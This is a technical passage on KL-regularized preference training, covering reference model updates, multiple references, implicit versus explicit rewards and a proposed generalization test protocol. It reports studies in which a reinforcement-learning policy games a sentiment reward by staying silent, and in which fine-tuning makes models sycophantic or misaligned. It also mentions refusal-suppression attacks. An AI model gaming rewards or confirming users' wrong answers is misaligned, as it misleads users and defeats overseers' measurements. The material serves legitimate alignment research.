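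Penalizing distance from a fixed reference model discourages good changes as well as bad ones, so some methods update the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to do this. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference model's weights a fraction α of the way toward the policy's at every step.

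The tilt formula shows what happens to the prior. If each round reaches its optimum for the same reward and the policy then becomes the next reference, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( k · r(y)/β )

This is the optimum for a single round with β/k. In the forged-prescription example with β = 5 and a reward gap of 3, the policy refuses 31% of the time after one round, 83% after five and 99% after ten. Each round uses the same β, but the original model's influence keeps shrinking. Real rounds usually end before they reach the optimum, so its influence shrinks more slowly than these figures suggest.

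With soft updates, the penalty almost disappears. At α = 0.8, one of the settings that worked well, the reference model is on average only a quarter of a step behind the policy, so the gradient weight stays close to 0.5 on every pair, however far the policy has moved from the original model. The learning rate and the length of training limit the total distance instead.

Updating the reference model still raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Llama 3 8B scored 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates every 32 steps. The instruction-tuned version gained less, going from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions another method, M-DPO, that also did better with a changing reference than with a fixed one.

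Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared policies at the same KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4 rated their responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The two approaches scored about the same at small divergences, but the policies with updated references scored higher at larger ones. At one matched divergence, those policies also kept more probability on both the chosen and the rejected responses in the data, so less had shifted to responses outside the data.

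Results depend on how often the reference is updated. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue, hard updates every 64 steps lost to plain DPO 51% to 30%. Updating every 512 steps, or only twice in the whole run, won by a few points. With Llama 3, training and generation became unstable at α = 0.9 or with hard updates more often than every 16 steps. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), replacing the reference between rounds also carries a risk, because if noisy labels have distorted the policy, the distortion becomes part of the next objective.

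Updating the reference also stops protecting the original model's behavior. If one round cuts safety warnings from 10% of answers to 5%, the next round penalizes departures from 5%, including a return to 10%. A separate penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original model would avoid this.

### Several references at once

One could also penalize the distance from several reference models, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solutions. For reverse KL, collect the terms that involve the references:

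Σ αᵢ KL( π ‖ πᵢ ) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log Π πᵢ(y)^αᵢ = KL( π ‖ G ) − log F

where G(y) = Π πᵢ(y)^αᵢ / F, and F is the sum of the products over all responses. F doesn't depend on the policy, so the several penalties are equivalent to one penalty toward G, the normalized weighted geometric mean of the references. The optimal policy is G(y) exp( r(y)/β ), normalized as usual.

For forward KL, the policy appears only inside a logarithm:

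Σ αᵢ KL( πᵢ ‖ π ) = constant − Σ A(y) log π(y), where A(y) = Σ αᵢ πᵢ(y)

This is a single forward-KL penalty from A, the ordinary weighted average.

Suppose one reference model gives a response a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, and the two agree on the relative odds of everything else. With equal weights, the average is 0.2505. For the geometric mean, multiply the odds, which are 1 and about 0.001, and take the square root. The result is 0.032, or a probability of 3.1%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies are:

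| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Combined reference | 3.1% | 25% |
| Policy, if the response scores 1 point above the rest | 99.9% | 93% |
| Policy, if it scores 1 point below the rest | 0.00014% | 2.3% |

If the second reference model gave the response a probability of exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, and the trained model could not produce the response however high its reward. Reverse KL therefore allows a response only if every reference model gives it nonzero probability, while forward KL requires only one to do so.

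Real language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so the veto is only partial. With the strict reference alone, the response needs a reward advantage of 0.69 to reach a probability of 50%. Adding the permissive reference halves this to 0.35, which corresponds to labelers preferring the response 59% of the time. A developer who adds a second reference for diversity may therefore weaken the first one's protection against harmful responses.

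A cautious reference under reverse KL helps keep new bad behavior rare. A specialist reference that reliably gives medical warnings is more useful under forward KL, because the geometric mean from reverse KL would suppress warnings that the other references seldom give. For the forward penalty, a developer can simply draw samples from each reference in proportion to its weight. The geometric mean is also easy to use in DPO, since F cancels and only the weighted average of the references' log ratios remains.

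The evidence for using several references is weak so far. In their main comparison on safety data, Wu and Echarghaoui found that DPO with a single reference ranked more held-out pairs correctly than every multiple-reference method they tried, for six of the seven references. On a second dataset, one multiple-reference method beat the single references, but by little more than the noise. Some multiple-reference runs failed numerically.

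These experiments didn't test the exact geometric mean. One group of methods used an earlier approximation, the harmonic mean, which gives the disputed response 0.3% instead of 3.1% in the example above. Another averaged separate DPO losses. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that conflicting penalties may give the policy contradictory gradients, which would be a problem for any method that combines references that disagree.

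### When the reference imitates someone trustworthy

Developers usually get a reference model that rarely behaves badly by training it to imitate people they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that a model can stay close to a good imitator of those people without staying close to the people themselves, so such a reference model may be less safe than it has seemed so far.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation training makes KL( trusted ‖ imitator ) small, and the penalty makes KL( policy ‖ imitator ) small, but neither limits KL( policy ‖ trusted ). Suppose a trusted person never forges a prescription, and the imitator does so once in a thousand requests but otherwise behaves the same. KL( trusted ‖ imitator ) is then only about 0.001 nats. If the policy is identical to the imitator, KL( policy ‖ imitator ) is zero, but KL( policy ‖ trusted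 ) is infinite.

The main theorem concerns new situations. Its imitator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people act and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Each additional bit of program length halves the weight. The agent then maximizes some utility U, such as total reward, over a long life. Let E be an event that has never happened before and now occurs. For any level of value v below the maximum, some policy achieves more than v, and its divergence from the imitator over the agent's remaining life, in bits, is less than

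d + K(U) + K(E) + K( v · ξ )

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant.

The proof works as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the trusted people. Build a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to pursuing U.
2. The second program is longer by at most the number of bits in the formula, so its prior weight is smaller by a limited factor.
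3. Before E, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to the switch. The policy can act on that probability and pay the penalty for it once.

If the formula came to 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the policy's divergence would be at most 13.9 nats. A program that can plan would take far more bits. At 1,000 bits the bound is 693 nats, which is huge for a single reply but small for an agent that acts for months. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after the switch.

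More imitation data helps very little. It makes simple events less likely to be new, so K(E) rises, but the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

Their experiment tested part of the argument on a real model. In a simulated conversation, the base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The policy's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a sentiment classifier. The researchers built the policy so that its KL divergence from the reference model, also Mixtral, could not exceed a set limit of either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

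With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and the classifier scored this as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit more of these exchanges into an episode. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the policy was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

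A KL divergence of 10 nats roughly means that the reference model would produce such a conversation once in 22,000 tries. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was closer to the reference model than to the people who wrote the training data. In longer episodes with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as common, even though the average KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor the total KL over a conversation.

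The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person, assigns each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help. In the earlier example, where two hypotheses assign an action probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the imitator assigns that action 0.001 and everything else 0.5. It asks for help the remaining 49.9% of the time.

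This is a stronger veto than the geometric mean. If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. The policy then diverges from the trusted person no more than it diverges from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the trusted person. With suitable settings, the correct hypothesis stays in the set with high probability, and requests for help become rarer over time.

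The researchers themselves raise most of the objections to this approach. No real system performs this kind of Bayesian reasoning, and nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. They hesitate to recommend an ensemble of models where a catastrophe is possible, because its members might all miss the same hypothesis. The imitator would also sometimes have to wait for help, and the constraint might rule out useful actions that no human would have thought of.

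The experiment also leaves a gap in the argument, because the theorem predicts simple policies on the grounds that maximizing reward has a short description, while silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The theorem also proves only that a bad policy with a small divergence exists, and training might not find it. The experiment used a base model as its reference, and a model fine-tuned to act as a teacher would probably make silence much less likely. The result is therefore another reason to prefer a fine-tuned reference, at least for conduct that the fine-tuning covers.

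### What the penalty does on other prompts

A KL penalty acts directly only on the prompts where training computes it. It can still protect other behavior through the shared weights, as the earlier experiments on misaligned models showed. Those experiments didn't test how much protection a developer can get from a small set of examples.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave models a task to learn and a set of alignment data less than a quarter the size of the task data. In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to give bad medical advice, and the researchers tried to stop it from becoming misaligned elsewhere. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat.

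In the other setting, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers it could have corrected, including claims about medicine. The alignment data in this setting showed an assistant correcting users who named the wrong capital city.

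The researchers compared seven methods:

- Mixing the alignment data into the training set, with or without extra weight.
- A KL penalty toward the original model on the alignment data.
- A penalty on squared changes in the hidden activations for those data.
- Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies along the alignment data's gradient.
- A DPO loss on preference pairs, added to the task loss.
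- O-LoRA, which trains separate low-rank adapters for the task and the alignment data and pushes them toward different directions.
- Safe LoRA, which adjusts the task adapter using the difference between an aligned model's weights and a base model's.

Most of these methods have a coefficient that, when raised, makes the model better aligned but worse at the task. Varying it traces a curve of alignment against task performance, and a better method has a curve that is higher on both measures. Every method involved some trade-off. Mixing in the alignment data didn't prevent misalignment by itself, and weighting the data heavily enough to prevent it hurt task performance. The KL penalty had the best curve overall, ahead of more elaborate methods, and training longer with it improved the trade-off further.

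The researchers think the KL penalty succeeds because it trains the model to stay consistent with the original model, whereas mixing trains it to reproduce the patterns of a particular dataset. Suppose the original model adds a warning to 30% of its answers to some question, and the one example in the data has a warning. Imitating that example pushes the rate toward 100%, but the penalty is lowest at 30%. The penalty also compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so each example provides more information.

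The alignment responses did not come from the original model, and some were good only in comparison with a worse alternative. If the original model had generated them, imitating them would have approximated a forward-KL penalty, and the gap between the methods might have been smaller, but the researchers haven't run that comparison. Both settings also used supervised fine-tuning on data with an obvious bias, and the sycophancy results varied widely between runs.

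The subject of the alignment data mattered a great deal. To stop the model from confirming wrong greatest common divisors, the researchers needed alignment data about greatest common divisors. A toy experiment showed the same pattern. The model first learned a rule for coloring points that applied to seven categories of trigger words. When it then learned to reverse the rule for one category, it lost the original rule in all the others. Adding examples with one word from another category restored the rule almost only for that word. Adding examples with five words from that category also helped with the rest of the category and, to some extent, with other categories.

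### Two lists

A penalty on every prompt discourages the changes a developer wants as well as the ones they don't. In the forged-prescription example, "refuse politely" had a smaller total penalty than "refuse more often" only if harmless prompts far outnumbered harmful ones. If the penalty covers only harmless prompts, "refuse politely" has the smaller penalty whatever the proportion of harmful prompts. The developer can also raise the penalty's coefficient without discouraging the new refusals.

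This suggests the following procedure:

1. Write down the behaviors to keep and the behaviors to change. "Explains how to kill a Linux process" belongs on the first list and "gives instructions for forging a prescription" on the second.
2. Collect prompts for each list. For the first, begin with harmless requests that resemble the ones on the second, such as questions about renewing a prescription, and then add more distant subjects. For rare behaviors, choose prompts on which the model shows them reliably. If a model gives a certain medical warning on only 1% of prompts, making those prompts a tenth of the list increases the average penalty for losing the warning tenfold.
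3. Sample the reference model on the first list and read the answers. Remove any prompt it answers badly, or use a better reference there, because the penalty will preserve bad answers as well as good ones.
4. Apply the preference loss or reward to the second list and the penalty only to the first, measured from a frozen model. Reverse KL mainly resists new behavior, and forward KL mainly resists the loss of existing behavior.
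5. Train with several coefficients and plot how much each list changes. Choose a point on that curve instead of copying a coefficient from another project.

Some prompts fit both lists. A developer may want to change the verdict in a response to a medical question but keep its clear language, and a KL penalty on the response can't preserve the language without also discouraging the change in verdict. Such a prompt should go on the second list, and similar questions whose verdicts are already right should go on the first.

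Removing the penalty on the second list also removes the protection it gives against reward errors on those prompts. A developer who trains against a learned reward should therefore keep a small penalty there, or bound the reward and stop early. With DPO, where β may restrain the policy only weakly, someone should also read newly sampled responses to those prompts during training.

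## Testing how far a small set of preferences generalizes

A list of behaviors to keep and behaviors to change covers only what a developer thought of. It can't show whether ten refusals taught the model to refuse forgery or to say "sorry", and a held-out set of similar pairs may not show it either. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models that ranked every held-out pair correctly but misranked almost every pair when the same answers were paraphrased.

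One study compared two ways of scoring a response. An explicit reward model, the kind used in RLHF, computes its score from the hidden state after the last token. DPO's implicit reward is β times the log of the density ratio. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so any difference in how they generalize has to come from how they compute a score from the network.

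### Two update rules

Suppose training takes one small gradient step on a pair, and the hidden states stay fixed. The explicit reward is r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩, where h is the hidden state after the response, u is a trained vector, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The step adds a multiple of h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) to u. The reward of any other response ȳ, on any prompt x̄, then changes by

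Δr(x̄, ȳ) = ηg · ⟨ h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ) is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The words of ȳ matter only through its hidden state. If the state after "certainly" resembles the state after "yes" more than the state after "no", a step that trains the model to prefer "yes" to "no" also raises the reward of "certainly".

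When answers are one token long, a training step that favors "yes" over "no" moves the output vector for "yes" toward the hidden state after the prompt and the vector for "no" away from it. Every other token's vector stays the same. The implicit rewards for "certainly" and "nope" change only because the probabilities have to add up to 1, so both rise or fall by the same amount.

In an invented example, the hidden states lie on a line, with "yes" at 1, "certainly" at 0.9, "nope" at −0.8 and "no" at −1. The model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each. One step changes the rewards as follows, in arbitrary units for each column:

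| Answer | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Certainly | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Nope | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| No (rejected) | −2.0 | −1.3 |

For longer answers, the implicit rule compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training pair. To first order,

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = ηgβ² · [ Σ ρ(ȳₖ, y⁺ₗ) ⟨hₖ, h⁺ₗ⟩ − Σ ρ(ȳₖ, y⁻ₗ) ⟨hₖ, h⁻ₗ⟩ ]

where each h is the hidden state just before the token in question. The coefficient ρ depends on the two tokens:

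ρ(a, b) = (1 if a = b, otherwise 0) − (probability of a in b's place) − (probability of b in a's place) + (overlap of the two next-token distributions)

The overlap is the sum, over all tokens, of the product of each token's two probabilities. In the example it is 0.34, so ρ is 0.54 for "yes" with itself and −0.46 for "certainly" with "yes". ρ tends to be negative for two different words that could easily replace each other. A step that favors one word lowers the other's probability more when their contexts are more alike.

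### The theorem and its assumptions

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the one-token result. They assume that the hidden states never change, that every training response is a single token, that both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. On pairs whose responses never appeared in training, the implicit reward is then exactly 50% accurate, because it gives any two new tokens the same reward and a tie counts as half. This holds however long training runs and however well the hidden states represent meaning.

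The explicit reward can do better. Let u* be the shortest vector that separates the winner from the loser by at least 1 on every training pair. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every new pair that u* ranks correctly. This guarantees little if the hidden states are badly organized, because u* may then do no better than chance.

The theorem identifies a mechanism, but only experiments can measure how much it matters, because real training changes the hidden states and real responses have many tokens.

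### Agreeing in other words

The simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained all the weights of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three seeds each, and measured how often each reward ranked agreement above disagreement:

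| Answers | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

Values of β from 0.005 to 0.1 gave similar results. A developer who tested only new prompts with the old wording would have seen a perfect score.

An accuracy of 2% is far below the theorem's 50%, so the implicit reward was systematically wrong. One possible reason is the wording. Both agreeing paraphrases start with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected answers start with "My judgement". Training makes "My" a less likely first word, which lowers the implicit reward of every answer that starts with it. The disagreeing paraphrases start with "I lean toward", and no rejected answer starts with "I". If this is the cause, agreeing paraphrases that started with "A" or "In" might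 have scored well. The experiment would still show that the implicit reward depends on particular words, but the 2% would be a poor estimate of how often ordinary paraphrases fail.

### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on full-length answers. They used either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from a dataset called RewardMATH. Both kinds of reward fitted over 99% of their training pairs. Their average accuracy on other pairs was:

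| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
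| Mathematics | Mathematics, RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on paraphrased chat pairs, but paraphrasing lowered both accuracies by about 7 points, and translation into French lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more than the implicit reward's. Most of the explicit reward's advantage on paraphrased pairs was already present on ordinary new chat pairs. Razin and colleagues explain that new pairs resemble the training pairs in meaning and structure but use different words, so even the ordinary test involves a change of wording. That is plausible, but the implicit reward could also have learned less from the 2,000 training pairs for some other reason.

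The mathematics runs are better evidence. The implicit and explicit rewards both reached 97% accuracy on new pairs from the same source, but on a second mathematics dataset the implicit reward fell to chance while the explicit one stayed near 99%. The two datasets may differ in more than wording, so this isn't a pure paraphrase test either.

When the subject changed, the implicit reward often did as well as the explicit one or better. It did better on code after both kinds of training, and on one of the two mathematics sets after chat training. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had found a more consistent advantage for explicit rewards. Implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on data like the training set, but across five settings with different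 test data, implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. They tested chat, web questions and summaries but not code, so the two studies don't contradict each other there.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a common explanation for the gap, which is that the model has to learn the harder task of writing them. To score every correct answer δ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ and β both at 0.1, that factor is 2.7, so a model that finds the right answer once in a billion tries could still recognize it reliably. They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid cycles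 from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the same model never wrote a valid one.

Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so choosing a better reference is unlikely to remove the dependence on particular words. That dependence comes from computing the reward through token probabilities.

### What reward accuracy reveals about the policy

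A DPO-trained policy's implicit reward measures how training changed each response's probability. The policy doesn't use it to choose what to write. Suppose the reference model answers "certainly" with probability 0.30 and "nope" with probability 0.001, and training reduces these to 0.06 and 0.0005. The implicit reward ranks "nope" above "certainly" because its probability fell by a smaller factor, but the policy still writes "certainly" 120 times as often. A wrong ranking means that training changed the relative probability of two responses in the wrong direction, but how often the policy writes each one also depends on the reference model's probabilities.

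The reward's accuracy matters more directly when a developer uses it to label new data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write new responses, labeled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward, and trained it again. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after the initial DPO training. After two rounds, it was 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones. The experiment measured general response quality in one small model and didn't test values.

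Experiments that test the policy itself are more relevant to values. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on safety preferences about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. One of their methods was KTO, a loss that labels single responses as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs. Applying KTO directly to base models raised the share of unflagged responses to these prompts from 33% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 48% to 76% for OLMo-3-7B. When supervised fine-tuning on cybercrime data preceded KTO, the share reached only 36% for Llama and 62% for OLMo.

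Refusals can therefore spread to a new kind of harm, but how much they spread depends heavily on the model that preference training starts from. The score counted responses that a moderation tool didn't flag, so even an evasive or meaningless response would pass.

### When some labels are wrong

Labeling errors are also a problem for small datasets. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze a model with two possible one-token answers, where one is right for some prompts and the other for the rest. Each kind of prompt has hidden states that cluster around their own direction, and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Each label is wrong with probability m. Their results cover the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses and assume that training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

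If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new prompts stays close to zero until m gets near one half. Otherwise, the number of pairs needed for reliable results grows at least in proportion to

1 / ( γ² (1 − 2m)² )

apart from logarithmic factors. Compared with perfect labels, this is 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of labels are wrong, 4 times when 25% are, and 100 times when 45% are. Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset are wrong. When γ is small, halving it quadruples the requirement.

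They then flipped labels in real datasets and averaged ten runs for each setting. Accuracy fell sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions", whose two kinds of statement lie close together in the models' hidden states, than for a more clearly separated trait, willingness to make bargains with agents one can't communicate with. The separation also depends on the model, and for the safety trait it was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. A developer can measure the separation before training and, if it is low, collect more pairs or check the labels.

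This guarantee concerns new prompts with the same two answers, so it doesn't apply to paraphrases of those answers. In the agree/disagree experiment, the implicit reward was perfect on new prompts with the old wording, as one would expect from this kind of result. The analysis also assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't cover labelers who consistently favor apologies.

### What faster learning rates promise

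Some theoretical results suggest that a KL penalty greatly reduces the data a learner needs. Zhao and colleagues show that, with reverse KL and good coverage, on the order of 1/ε examples are enough to come within ε of the highest possible value of reward minus penalty. Learners generally need at least on the order of 1/ε² examples to come within ε of the highest possible reward, but that is a different objective, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

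The formula for the optimum shows where the faster rate comes from. For any policy, the shortfall in the penalized objective is β · KL( π ‖ π* ). Suppose the learner's reward is wrong by an amount d(y) that varies between responses, and it computes the optimal policy for that wrong reward. For small errors, the shortfall is approximately

variance of d under π* / (2β)

The squared error of a fitted reward typically shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so this shortfall does too. The loss in true reward can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√n.

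In the forged-prescription example with β = 5, the reference model refuses 20% of the time, the true reward gap is 3, and the penalized optimum refuses 31% of the time. If the learner estimates the gap as 2.5, its policy refuses 29% of the time. This policy scores only 0.005 below the optimum on the penalized objective, but it earns 2.12 less reward than a policy that always refuses. Perfect data would reduce that shortfall only to 2.06. The faster rate describes how quickly the learner approaches the best policy given the prior, which is still a bad policy if the prior is bad.

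Zhao and colleagues' bound on the number of examples is proportional to 1/(βε), so a stronger penalty makes learning look easier. If β is enormous, the target is the reference model and the learner needs no preference data.

A developer who cares about true reward has to lower β as ε shrinks. The penalized optimum can earn less true reward than always refusing, by as much as β · ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6β. Keeping this gap below ε requires a β of about ε/1.6, which makes the bound proportional to 1/ε² again.

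Penalties other than KL can also give the fast rate. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove that an online learner's accumulated shortfall can grow as slowly as the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds under any strongly convex penalty, even when preferences are cyclic. They also need a coverage assumption and include the penalty in the shortfall. A developer can't tell from any of these rates whether the prior was good, so they have to test the trained model.

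### A proposed four-part protocol

The following protocol is a proposal. It combines pieces of the experiments above and of earlier ones, and it has no track record as a whole. For the forged-prescription pairs, the four parts would be:

1. **Paraphrases that keep the meaning.** Rewrite the refusals and the instructions so that they share as few words as possible with the training responses, as in "That's something I have to decline, though a pharmacist can explain renewals." Vary the first words, so that no opening from the training data appears on only one side. A language model can do the rewriting, but someone should check it. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their machine-written paraphrases and found one that changed the meaning.
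2. **Minimal edits that reverse the meaning.** Keep the apology and the polite tone, but change "can't" to "can" and continue with the instructions. *TD-DPO* (2026) uses pairs that differ in only a few key tokens to train a model for conversations about autism. Such pairs are just as useful for testing.
3. **The same value in a new domain.** Ask for a forged bank statement or a fake university degree.
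4. **Unrelated conduct that should not move.** Include the Linux question, the soup recipe, and rare behaviors such as medical warnings and admissions of doubt.

The three readings of the ten pairs differ on parts 3 and 4 as described earlier. On parts 1 and 2, they predict:

| Test | "Refuse politely" | "Refuse more often" | "Use the word sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal without "sorry" | More likely | More likely | Little change |
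| "Sorry", then the instructions | Less likely | Less likely | More likely |

Parts 1 and 2 use prepared responses, so the developer can compute their log ratios directly. In RLHF, the reward model should score the same responses. Parts 3 and 4 need new samples from the policy, because the policy's ranking of prepared responses may not match what it generates.

It is difficult to decide which conduct is unrelated to the trained value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four base models on one value at a time, with 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. They then tested how far each model sided with 66 values when these conflicted with others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one affected the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the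 models' activations when applying the values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer should therefore add to part 4 any conduct whose activations resemble those of the trained value, even if their descriptions look unrelated. Activation similarity is still only a partial predictor, so the list also needs some randomly chosen conduct.

### Data sizes and seeds

A single run at one dataset size can't show whether a result is stable or accidental. A reasonable plan is to train on nested sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 5,000 preference pairs, with at least three seeds for each, and to redraw the smallest sets several times because their results depend on which pairs they contain.

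Studies from 2026 suggest that most of the change happens within this range. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), DPO on 65 or 97 pairs improved a small model's sonnets by less than 0.3 points on a 100-point measure of text overlap. DPO on 325 pairs made from 65 prompts brought no gain, so the number of distinct prompts may matter more than the number of pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports gains on reasoning tasks, including some outside the training domain, from 1,000 selected pairs. Training on the best 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

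In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), attacks meant to suppress refusals succeeded 24.0% of the time against a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on 1,000 high-quality pairs, and 25.0% after training on 5,000 unfiltered pairs. Each result comes from a single run, so the two are best treated as equal. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports that training on 1,871 filtered examples improved Mistral-7B but had mixed results on Llama, and it rejects the general claim that less data is better. These results all measure task performance or resistance to attacks. They help with choosing a dataset size, but a model that learned the wrong rule could still score well on such tests.

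Two hundred prompts are enough for the first three parts, since a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Measuring rare behavior takes far more samples. If 1% of the reference model's answers express doubt, 3,000 samples would contain about 30 such answers. A tenfold drop would reduce that to about 3, a clear difference.

### Comparing the results with the computed costs

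The last step is to compare the measured changes with the changes expected under the penalty. Suppose the training objective was reverse KL with β = 1 and a reward gap of 3, and the refusal rate on requests for forged prescriptions rose from 20% to 83%. If the reward depended only on whether the model refuses, the optimal policy would multiply the probability of every refusal by the same factor. Whatever the wording, each refusal would then have a log ratio of 1.43, and each response that gives instructions would have a log ratio of −1.57.

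If paraphrases without "sorry" average 0.2 and those with it average 1.6, training has rewarded the word. A small shift in style adds up over a long response, so the comparison should use responses of similar length and average over many of them.

The same formula helps locate the cause of a change in unrelated behavior. Suppose refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. At β = 0.1, that increase requires a reward gap of 0.24 in favor of refusing. In RLHF, the developer can check whether the reward model scores refusals that much higher than helpful answers on those prompts. If it does, the reward model learned to favor refusals, and the remedy is better preference data. If it scores the helpful answers higher, the shift probably came through the shared weights, and a penalty on harmless prompts is more promising.

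DPO has no separate reward model to inspect, but we can still train models with two values of β, as in the earlier test, and compare the size of the unwanted change at the same training loss. If that change depends on the learning rate but hardly on β, the effective prior came mostly from the weights and the optimizer.

Developers can also compare models trained with different seeds. If some learn "refuse politely" and others learn "use the word sorry" from the same pairs, the data and the penalty don't determine which rule is learned. If every model still learns "use the word sorry" at 5,000 pairs, the data and the penalty together favor the wrong rule. In both cases the developer needs pairs that separate the two rules, such as the ties described earlier.
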